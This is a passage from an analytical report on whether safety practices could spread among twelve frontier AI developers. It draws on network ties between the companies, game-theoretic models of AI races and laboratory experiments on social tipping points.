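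It is hard to know how much weight to give these models. A review of the field, *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno, 2024), concluded that researchers had hardly tested them against data. The averaged equations are also less reliable for small groups. *Insights from exact social contagion dynamics on networks with higher-order structures* (2023) proves that these equations become exact when everyone is tied to everyone else, but only as the population grows without limit.

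### How the developers are connected

The best-documented connection between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement, and its *Membership* page still lists the same six companies. The other six of the twelve frontier developers (xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are not members, so the Forum connects 15 of the 66 possible pairs.

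All the members signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), testified to Congress that the channel is private. Within the Forum, a company can hear about a practice from five peers, so the bridges between members are very wide.

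The Forum also issues public guidance that non-members can use. Its *Publications* list begins with a brief on red-teaming in October 2023 and later covers safety frameworks (November 2024) and third-party assessments (August 2025). The brief on frameworks came more than a year after Anthropic published the first safety framework, so the Forum didn't start that practice, though it may have helped make later frameworks more alike. If guidance reaches six members on the same day and they all change a practice soon afterwards, the timing won't show whether they followed the Forum or one another.

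Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. All three already belong to the Forum, so unless the new body also admits developers outside the Forum, it would add ties only among companies that are already closely connected.

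Staff who change employers create ties between developers that don't appear in membership lists. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI, moved to Anthropic, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. The Inflection hires were closer to a wide bridge than Leike's move, because many colleagues with shared habits moved together. DeepSeek has recruited largely from Chinese universities, so it has fewer such ties to American developers.

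Outside evaluators also connect developers. METR and Apollo Research have both tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that has studied one company's safeguards knows what to look for at the next, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents it from sharing details. METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it could do so using their published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), without contacting the developers. Such testing therefore creates a much weaker tie.

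Money and computing power connect many of the same companies. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and has invested in several developers. An investor with stakes in two developers could press both to adopt the same practice, and their adoption would again have a common cause. Chinese developers have similar ties, since Alibaba has invested in Z.ai.

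Customers can have a similar effect. A bank that buys models from three developers may send all three the same security questionnaire. Amazon and Microsoft offer DeepSeek's models through their cloud services, but a bank that uses them this way has no contract with DeepSeek and so has little leverage over its safety practices.

Alibaba has at least one formal tie to its American rivals. In August 2026 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a standards body for AI agents to which Anthropic and OpenAI also belong. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, joined in October, when the foundation had 305 members. The foundation's work includes security and governance, but a body that large, with banks and software companies among its members, is unlikely to put much pressure on any one developer over a safety practice.

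The press and open publications reach every AI developer. Engineers at DeepSeek can read a new OpenAI system card on the day it appears, and OpenAI's engineers have the same access to DeepSeek's papers.

### A nearly complete network

Each of the twelve developers can therefore see anything the other eleven announce or publish. If each needed to see two adopters before adopting, any two companies would convert the other ten in a single round, however they were connected. Centola and Macy's analysis assumes a sparse network, but this one is nearly complete, so clustering and bridges should matter little for the spread of pledges and published documents. The number of adopters matters much more, as does their identity if companies give some rivals more weight than others.

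A denser network can hinder adoption, because companies may also count the rivals that have not adopted. In the ring, a firm adopted once two of its four neighbours, or 50 percent, had done so. If each firm keeps the 50 percent rule but watches all eleven others, it needs six adopters, and the two adjacent firms that converted the whole ring now convert nobody. Centola and Macy noted this effect of adding ties. A developer known to reject a practice could therefore hinder adoption more in a nearly complete network than in a sparse one.

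A company can also see what a rival does and give it no weight. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral could read the American companies' safety frameworks, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they had published none of their own by June 2026. The three Chinese companies may mainly compare themselves with one another. If each counted only the other two, a threshold of three could never be met, however many American companies published. In that case, a first framework from Alibaba would do more to persuade DeepSeek and Z.ai than another one from the United States.

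### Know-how that moves with people

Ties between developers still matter for practices that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and can't fully write down. Model cards and safety frameworks require little tacit knowledge, because a company can copy the examples its rivals have published.

Red-teaming for dangerous biological knowledge takes experience. Testers have to judge which questions would matter to someone building a weapon, and whether a model failed a test because it lacked the knowledge or because they asked badly. Monitoring a company's own AI agents also takes experience, for instance to tell a false alarm from a real problem. Hosting embedded evaluators requires staff who know how to give outsiders useful access without exposing trade secrets. For these practices, the relevant ties between developers are staff moves, shared evaluators and private exchanges,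 which form a much sparser network than public documents do.

Long ties are probably valuable here. One experienced team can teach a method to a new employer without a second team confirming it, so the know-how should spread as a simple contagion. An evaluator that starts working with Mistral, or a red team that moves there, would open a new route, while another link between Google and OpenAI would mostly duplicate existing ones. The decision to use the know-how may still depend on how many rivals have already adopted the practice. From outside, a developer that is willing but unable to carry out a practice would look the same as one that is able but unwilling.

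Companies also have good reasons to keep some of this knowledge private. A public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers as well as defenders, so the Forum's members share such material only among themselves. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai can read most of what their American rivals publish about safety, but they have no access to what the Forum's members share privately.

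## Models of AI races in which safety is costly

In the threshold examples so far, every company was willing to adopt a practice once enough of its rivals had. This may not hold for a practice that slows a company down, because a company that skips it can win customers from rivals that follow it. The companies may then be in Schelling's many-person prisoner's dilemma, which has no critical mass.

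### The gain from adopting

Take one of the twelve frontier developers at a moment when k of its 11 rivals have adopted a practice. Its gain from adopting, compared with not adopting, is

G(k) = g − c − d(11 − k)

Here g is the private gain, for instance from customers who prefer a tested model, c is the direct cost of staff and computing power, and d is how far the company falls behind each rival that has not adopted the practice. The company adopts if G(k) is zero or more.

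Suppose g is 5, c is 3 and d is 0.5. A company that adopts alone ends up 3.5 worse off, because it gains 2 from the practice itself but loses 5.5 to its 11 rivals. Each further adopter reduces that loss by 0.5, so G reaches zero at k = 7. Seven adopters are enough to bring in an eighth, and the rest then follow. But each of the seven has only six fellow adopters, so G is −0.5 for them, and whatever pushed them to adopt has to last until the eighth joins.

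If g is only 2, a developer loses more than it gains by following the practice even when everyone follows it, so there is no critical mass. A penalty of 2 for not adopting, imposed by a regulator or a large customer, restores a critical mass at k = 9.

| Rivals that have adopted | g = 5 | g = 2 | g = 2, with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
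| 9 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

When all 11 rivals have adopted, the last term is zero and G is g − c, so a critical mass can exist only if the private gain exceeds the direct cost. The ground lost to rivals affects only its size. With g at 5, halving d to 0.25 lowers the critical mass from seven to three, and if d is below about 0.18, every company adopts without waiting for others. With g at 2, each company is worse off adopting even if d is zero.

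The size of a penalty matters in a similar way. With g at 2, a penalty below 1 achieves nothing, one between 1 and 6.5 creates a critical mass, and a larger one, such as a strict statute would impose, makes every company adopt the practice regardless of what its rivals do. The formula assumes that all twelve companies are identical. If g, c and d differ between them, each company has its own threshold of 11 − (g − c)/d, and the threshold curves described earlier apply.

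### Coordination game or prisoner's dilemma

When g is 5, the game is a coordination game, in which both universal adoption and no adoption are stable. When g is 2, it may be a prisoner's dilemma, but only if all the companies would be better off with universal adoption than with none. Suppose each adopter also makes an industry-wide accident less likely, which is worth 0.3 to each of its rivals. Under universal adoption, each company then gains 3.3 from its rivals' adoption and loses 1 from its own, so it is 2.3 better off than if no company adopted. But any company could still gain 1 by dropping out.

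People disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that the prize may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. G(k) leaves out this second effect because it holds rivals' choices fixed. A company that expects its restraint to make rivals less likely to race has a further reason to hold back.

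### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. All the teams share a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

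The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the chance to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

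The race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found only one equilibrium for each set of conditions. Lower enmity makes every team somewhat safer, but there is no second, safer equilibrium that a few careful teams could tip the others into. The model therefore does not support the idea of a critical mass, partly because safety in it is a matter of degree.

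### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead gives developers two possible actions, SAFE and UNSAFE. In each round of a race, a SAFE developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE one pays nothing and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example. The first to finish takes a large prize, which developers split if they tie. A developer that has been unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p. The simulation pairs up 100 such developers, who tend to copy the strategies of those who earned more.

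When the prize is close, the results fall into three zones, depending on the speed of unsafe development, s, and the risk, p. If p is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent in the example, developers earn more when everyone is unsafe, and unsafe behaviour spreads. If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, they earn more when everyone is safe, and safety spreads. In the dilemma zone between these values, they would earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. These earnings are the developers' own and don't include harm to the public, so the low-risk zone isn't a case for letting companies skip safety work.

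The dilemma zone includes both prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games. A developer who faces a safe rival can stay safe and split the prize, or switch to unsafe and win all of it sooner, at the risk of losing everything. Ignoring the small earnings in each round, switching earns more on average if (1 − p)s is more than one half, which in the example means a risk below 67 percent. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33 and 67 percent, and a coordination game in the rest of the zone, above 67 percent.

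Under these payoffs, the tipping point of the coordination game is where safe developers make up q/(1 − q) of the population, where q = (1 − p)s. Above that share, they earn more than unsafe developers.

| Chance of disaster | Kind of game | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Developers earn more if all are unsafe | None |
| 50 percent | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 70 percent | Coordination game | 82 percent |
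| 90 percent | Coordination game | 18 percent |

For a company with 11 rivals, those two tipping points correspond to about nine and about two safe rivals. Small differences in risk can therefore determine whether persuading a few companies is hopeless, difficult or easy, and nobody knows the risk to within 20 percentage points.

Han and colleagues found that when each race had more than two developers, the dilemma zone grew and the high-risk zone where safety spreads by itself disappeared. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins the race, so the result is discouraging for a field of twelve developers.

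A common remedy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to copy the other player's last move, which rewards restraint and punishes cheating. Copying made no difference in a short race. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) reports the same result and concludes that short races need other measures. When the prize was far off, earnings in each round mattered more, and safe developers did well as long as unsafe ones ran a high enough risk of exposure or disaster.

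### Hubs

In that simulation, any developer could race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. On a grid where each developer competed with four neighbours, the results changed little. On scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe development became much less common in short races.

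They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. Safety rose sharply among the other developers as the hubs became safe. In long races, one safe hub in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to convert everyone.

How strongly this supports concentrating on a few influential companies depends on how the simulation counts success. Hubs add up their winnings from every rival, so they earn more than other developers, who then copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of links, the results were close to those on the grid. The twelve frontier developers nearly all compete with one another, so none of them has many more links than the rest. Others might still copy a market leader more because of its profits or reputation, which the number of links does not capture.

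### Promises with penalties

A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and companies could agree to such a penalty among themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that can promise each other to be safe before they race. The promise holds only if both agree. Punishment for breaking it slows down both the developer that broke it and the rival that punishes. Developers that refuse to promise can be unsafe without being punished.

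In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it, punished cheats, and were unsafe towards anyone who refused to commit, so refusing brought no advantage over them. Punishment worked best when it slowed the punisher much less than the cheat, for instance by 0.3 units of speed compared with 1. When it slowed both equally, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results.

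The model makes commitment easier than it would be in practice. Its promises are between pairs of developers, so a developer can be safe with one rival and unsafe with another. A real company releases the same AI system to everyone, so it can't drop its precautions toward a single holdout without also dropping them toward the companies that kept their promises.

Bad publicity can also serve as a penalty. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulated developers and users with press coverage that could damage an unsafe developer's reputation. Safe development spread in some conditions, but not when the coverage was unreliable, or when safety or access to the coverage cost too much. Journalists can easily check whether a company has published a document, but careless testing is much harder to detect, so publicity probably does more to get companies to publish their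 safety practices than to carry them out.

### Recent models of speed

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Economists have since modelled whether rival firms could slow down without a government forcing them to.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety.

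The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would gain by racing. If it is above 1, racing by both firms is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, which makes the race a coordination game. This middle range exists only because each firm's progress lowers the other's profits.

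Secrecy makes restraint harder. In one version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a product, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the other responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the other firm finds out soon enough. Embedded evaluators might help if they were free to report how capable a company's internal models are.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about companies acting alone. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the main example, each spends 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one company cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule that imposed the same cut on all three would lower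 the risk to 6 percent. A voluntary pledge to follow that rule would collapse because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by speeding up again.

Safety work alone left most of the risk in place. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies raced harder, and the risk fell from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the risk was 4 percent. Even if every company adopts a useful safety practice, they could thus offset part of its benefit by going faster.

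These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the companies chose to race at 50 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example.

Most of these models find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, two companies devote 11 percent of their computing power to capabilities, three devote 50 percent, and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them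 worse off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also have the opposite effect, because a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

### What the models leave open

In these models, a critical mass is possible only under some conditions. The models can't show whether real developers face those conditions, because nobody has measured how much a company itself gains from a safety practice, how far it falls behind its rivals by adopting the practice, or how likely a disaster is. A company may roughly know the first two for itself, but it has little reason to publish them.

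Many of the models also simplify the industry in ways that affect their results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and a rate of safety progress that neither can change. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most existing work studies winner-takes-all races. AI companies currently share the market, so these models probably overstate how much a company would lose from a short delay. The review also calls for research on shared safety infrastructure, users' trust and public scandals, any of which could increase what a developer gains by adopting safety practices or reduce what it loses.

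A company's position in the race may also affect its threshold. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, those furthest behind would have the highest thresholds and be the last to join a cascade, even if they valued safety as much as the leaders.

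### Which practices a company can afford to adopt alone

The four practices differ in how much a company loses by going first. The ranking here is a judgement based on what each practice involves, since no one has measured these losses.

Of these practices, publishing a model card takes the least extra work. The developer has usually run the tests already, and writing up the results hardly delays a release, so both c and d are small. Many companies would gain from publishing one even if no rival did, so their threshold is zero and a critical mass is unnecessary.

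Red-teaming takes more resources, including skilled staff and sometimes weeks before a release. It also benefits a company whatever its rivals do, because the company can find embarrassing faults before its customers do. This gives companies a stronger incentive to look for ordinary faults than for rare and catastrophic ones, where most of the harm would fall on other people. Thorough testing for whether a model helps with biological weapons is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than testing for abusive language is.

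Of the four practices, hosting embedded evaluators fits the coordination game best. Evaluators don't necessarily delay releases, but they may learn trade secrets or publish unwelcome findings. If only one company hosts them, it looks worse than rivals whose problems stay hidden. If most of its rivals host them too, the comparison is fairer, and refusing may look suspicious.

A frontier safety framework is cheap to publish but can be extremely expensive to carry out, because it may require a company to stop developing a model that crosses a danger threshold. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. It also cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments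 has to keep paying for them during a pause.

The same company can therefore gain from publishing a framework alone and face a prisoner's dilemma when the framework requires it to stop. Decoupling is most tempting under these conditions.

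## Experiments on tipping points and reinforcement

Models of thresholds, networks and races all assume that actors respond to how many others have adopted a practice. Experiments can test this assumption because researchers can control how many adopters each participant sees. The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public making minor decisions for small rewards. Their behaviour is good evidence that reinforcement and tipping exist, but much weaker evidence of how many AI companies would have to adopt a safety practice before the rest of the industry followed.

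### Hearing from more than one contact

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) built an online health community to test whether a behaviour spreads better through clustered ties or random ones. The 1,528 participants came from health websites. Each had an anonymous profile and six or eight "health buddies", whom they couldn't contact directly. Participants got an email when a buddy registered for a new forum with ratings of health resources. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

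Centola randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often buddies with one another. In the random networks, everyone had just as many buddies, but few of those buddies were connected to each other. Centola ran six pairs of networks for three weeks, with 98 to 144 people in each network. In the clustered networks, an average of 54 percent of people joined the forum, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and the forum spread more than four times as fast.

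Participants were much more likely to register after hearing from a second buddy than after hearing from one, and a third buddy raised the likelihood a little more. Reinforcement also seemed to keep people interested. HealthDay, a medical news service, reported that 15 percent of members with one buddy in the forum returned to it, compared with over 30 percent of those with two and over 40 percent of those with three.

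This supports only a loose form of Centola and Macy's argument about long ties. Each network began with a single seed that sent the first emails, so the first person to register must have heard from only one contact. If everyone had needed two, nobody would have registered. Centola also randomised the shape of the networks but not the number of emails each person received, so comparing people who received one email with people who received two gives weaker evidence than comparing the networks.

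Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, used a marketing campaign on a phone network of 48 million people to randomise how many of a customer's friends were encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Some customers had one encouraged friend and others had two. Many of the encouraged friends ignored the coupon, so the researchers used the random encouragement to estimate the effect of friends who did take it up.

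Among about 2.5 million people, having one friend who had adopted raised the chance of adopting within a week by about 1 percentage point, and having two raised it by about 6. If each friend's effect had been independent, as in a simple contagion, two would have raised it by about 2 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for two friends is wide, at roughly 4 to 8 points, but even the low end is well above 2.

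Lee and colleagues also showed with simulations that reinforcement can be invisible in the overall adoption curve. While adoption is rare, few people have two friends who have adopted a practice, so one that benefits from reinforcement spreads much like one that doesn't. The curves looked different only when reinforcement or contagiousness was very strong. A chart of how many AI developers publish model cards each year therefore can't show whether reinforcement played a part.

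### Overturning a convention

The best-known figure for a tipping point, 25 percent, comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the website paired players at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. Both partners earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed but not who the partner was. Every group soon settled on one name.

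Confederates working for the researchers then began typing a different name and never switched. In five groups they made up at most 21 percent of players, and the old name survived. On average, 6 percent of the other players in these groups were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

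The tipping point in this game was somewhere between 21 and 25 percent. Every group below it failed and every group above it succeeded, so ten groups were enough to show that a tipping point existed, but too few to locate it precisely.

### Why the figure is not a constant

Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point of about 25 percent from a simple model in which each player types the name that their partners have used most often in recent rounds. The model fitted the players best with a memory of about 12 rounds, and with that setting it correctly predicted around 80 percent of their choices.

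In this model, a committed minority wins when some players happen to meet the new name unusually often and switch, because each switch makes the next more likely. If a quarter of the group always types the new name and everyone else still types the old one, the chance that a player has met the new name in most of the rounds they remember is 5 percent with a memory of four rounds, about 1.4 percent with 12, and practically zero with 100. Longer memories therefore protect the old convention, and in the simulations the tipping point rose from a little over 10 percent with a memory of four rounds to 40 percent with a memory of 100.

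Payoffs matter just as much. If the new name pays twice as much as the old one, a player does better by switching once more than a third of remembered partners have used it, instead of more than half. With a quarter of the group committed and a memory of 12 rounds, the chance that a player has seen enough partners use the new name to switch rises from 1.4 to 16 percent. In the simulations, a committed minority of less than 10 percent was then enough to tip the group. When players preferred the old name, the minority had to be larger.

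Group size has little effect on the tipping point in large populations. In simulations with 1,000 to 100,000 players, the tipping point stayed at 24.2 percent. In small groups, chance has a larger effect, and the committed share can change only in large steps. A group of 20 can have four committed members (20 percent) or five (25 percent), but it can't have exactly 24.2 percent.

The outcome also depends on the number of rounds. After 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, simulated minorities of 25 to 30 percent had not always finished converting the group. After 100 rounds, nearly all minorities above the tipping point had succeeded.

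Other research has produced figures from under 1 percent to about 40 percent, most of which Iacopini and colleagues collected.

| Setting | Share needed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in written English and Spanish | As low as 0.3 percent | Historical texts |
| Simulated naming game | 10 percent | Model |
| Naming game with varying strength of commitment | 10 to 40 percent | Model |
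| Naming a face in groups of 20 to 30 | About 25 percent | Experiment |
| Women in corporate leadership | About 30 percent | Observation |
| Later work on gender conventions | Nearly 40 percent | Observation |

Averaging these figures would make little sense. Those for gender conventions are hypotheses drawn from case studies, in which nobody varied the size of the minority. The figure for written language may partly reflect common causes. In Spanish, for instance, writers recently went back from "sólo" to "solo" for the word "only", and Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, suggest that the unaccented form may have replaced the accented one because it is easier to type on American keyboards. If so, many writers had the same reason to switch and needed little influence from a small minority.

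### When standing out is costly

Neither name in the naming game was better than the other. Many real practices last even though most people would prefer a different one, because whoever changes first is worse off for it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, recreated this problem with 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, divided into 54 small societies, most with 20 members.

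In each period, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. As the game went on, one student after another began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Everyone knew this was happening. But two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the society was choosing the other colour, so the first students to try green paid the most.

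The tipping point in this game is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*, where *b* is the extra reward for choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. If *b* is zero, green becomes worthwhile only when half the society has chosen it, because a mismatch is then equally likely with either colour. A larger reward lowers the tipping point, to 43 percent when *b* is 14 percent of *p* and to 30 percent when *b* is 40 percent of *p*.

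Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would change if their tipping point was below about 35 percent and otherwise stay with blue. The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 societies in the main comparison. None of the six with a tipping point of 43 percent changed, while all six at 30 percent and five of the six at 23 percent did. Students in another six societies set the penalty themselves. They set it too high, which put the average tipping point at 40 percent, and only one of the six changed. Students tended to raise the penalty after a costly mismatch, which made the next attempt at change even harder.

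The researchers then kept the tipping point at 43 percent and tried other ways to start a change.

| Change to the game | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| A poll of which colour students preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences in other societies | 4 of 6 |
| Societies half the usual size | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for the first students to lead the change | 3 of 6 |
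| Instant feedback on what others were choosing | 1 of 6 |

The poll worked without changing anyone's payoffs, because students learned that most of the others also wanted to switch and could expect them to act on it. Rewards for leaders produced many early movers in every society, but often too few people were willing to join them. Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts, probably because would-be leaders quickly saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue.

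Most of the students who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming. An AI company whose leaders have a similar temperament might also adopt a safety practice first at a loss, but its investors may not accept the loss for long.

### When a choice signals identity

In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) tested whether group loyalty could stop a change that money would otherwise bring about. Around the 2020 American presidential election, they formed groups of 12 people who all supported the same party, though the participants didn't know this. The analysis covered 805 people in 68 groups.

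Randomly paired participants chose between two options and earned 200 points each if they matched or 50 if they didn't. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers offered a random half of its members 350 points for choosing the other, whatever their partner did. The remaining members kept their old payoffs, so switching earned them more only if more than half of their likely partners had switched.

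In some groups the two options were the symbols @ and #. In the others they were pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in triumph, and each of these groups settled on its own candidate. The pictures did not affect the payoffs.

| Labels | Switched, among those paid to | Switched, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral symbols | 94 percent | 76 percent |
| Political pictures | 66 percent | 22 percent |

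With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people the researchers paid. With political pictures, about a third of the paid members turned down at least 150 extra points a round, worth $1.50 if that round counted towards their earnings. Although about 44 percent of members in these groups chose the new option, far more than the 25 percent that tipped the naming game, the rest didn't follow.

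Companies might likewise resist a safety practice that they associate with a rival or a foreign government. A Chinese developer, for example, might resist a framework that it sees as American policy, even if adopting it would help win customers abroad. Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between a choice and an identity before promoting the choice. For AI, an international standards body might do this by publishing a practice under a neutral name. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of identity, because the sums in the game were tiny and profit probably matters more in a company's decisions.

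### Thresholds for apps and policies

Tipping points also vary because the same people respond differently to different choices. In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024), Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani asked 300 people which messaging apps they would install and 296 people which energy policies they would support. Each option listed its features and the percentage of the person's friends or peers who had already chosen it.

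They estimated each person's threshold from these choices. As in Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's bandwagon formula, the threshold is the person's resistance to the option divided by the weight they give to other people's choices. For one of the energy policies, most people's support or rejection would not depend on their peers. Thresholds for one of the apps were much more evenly spread, as expected for a product that is more useful when friends also have it.

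Tanase and colleagues used the estimated thresholds to predict choices they had left out of the estimation, and their predictions were more accurate than those made with random thresholds. A researcher could estimate thresholds before anyone adopts a safety practice by asking similar questions of the people who decide on such practices at AI companies. The answers would be hypothetical, and executives might answer with public relations in mind, which participants in an online survey have no reason to do.

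### From people to companies

A player in these games could change course in seconds. A developer considering embedded evaluators needs agreement from executives, lawyers, security staff and perhaps investors, which can take months. Companies are therefore likely to follow one another more slowly and less regularly than people in a laboratory. Researchers also have only one group of frontier developers to study, whereas the Human Nature Lab's *A Randomized Controlled Field Trial of Social Contagion* (2025) covered 176 villages in Honduras.

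The stakes also differ. A convention that people can change without loss, like the name of a face, most resembles the layout of a model card. The colour experiment is a better guide to practices that demand more, but everyone in it eventually preferred the new option. If a safety practice leaves a company worse off even when all its rivals follow it, *b* is negative. The formula then gives a tipping point of 75 percent when the loss is half the maximum penalty for standing out, and no tipping point when the loss is larger than that penalty. Andreoni and colleagues didn't test this range, but the result matches the prisoner's dilemma in the race models.

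The 25 percent figure depends on players in the naming game learning about the group from one anonymous partner at a time. A committed 25 percent could win over the rest because some players happened to meet committed members several times in a row and overestimated their number. AI developers can see all their rivals' pledges and published documents at once. If three of the 12 frontier developers committed to a new practice, each of the other nine would know that only three of its 11 rivals had adopted it. With payoffs like those in the naming game, it would wait until six had. The 25 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to AI companies, and no other fixed percentage would either, because the tipping point would depend on the costs and benefits of each practice.

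Companies in open rivalry can also negotiate, make conditional commitments and punish a company that breaks its word, none of which the players could do. A public statement of what each company would do if the others agreed might work like the poll in the colour experiment, as long as most of them want the change.

The small number of developers need not prevent a tipping point. The groups that switched when using neutral symbols had about 12 members, the same as the number of frontier developers. In the colour experiment, halving the size of the societies made change more likely, because each person who switched was a larger part of the whole. But the smaller societies also took longest to complete the change and had the lowest average earnings of any version of the game, which would worry a company thinking of adopting a safety practice early.

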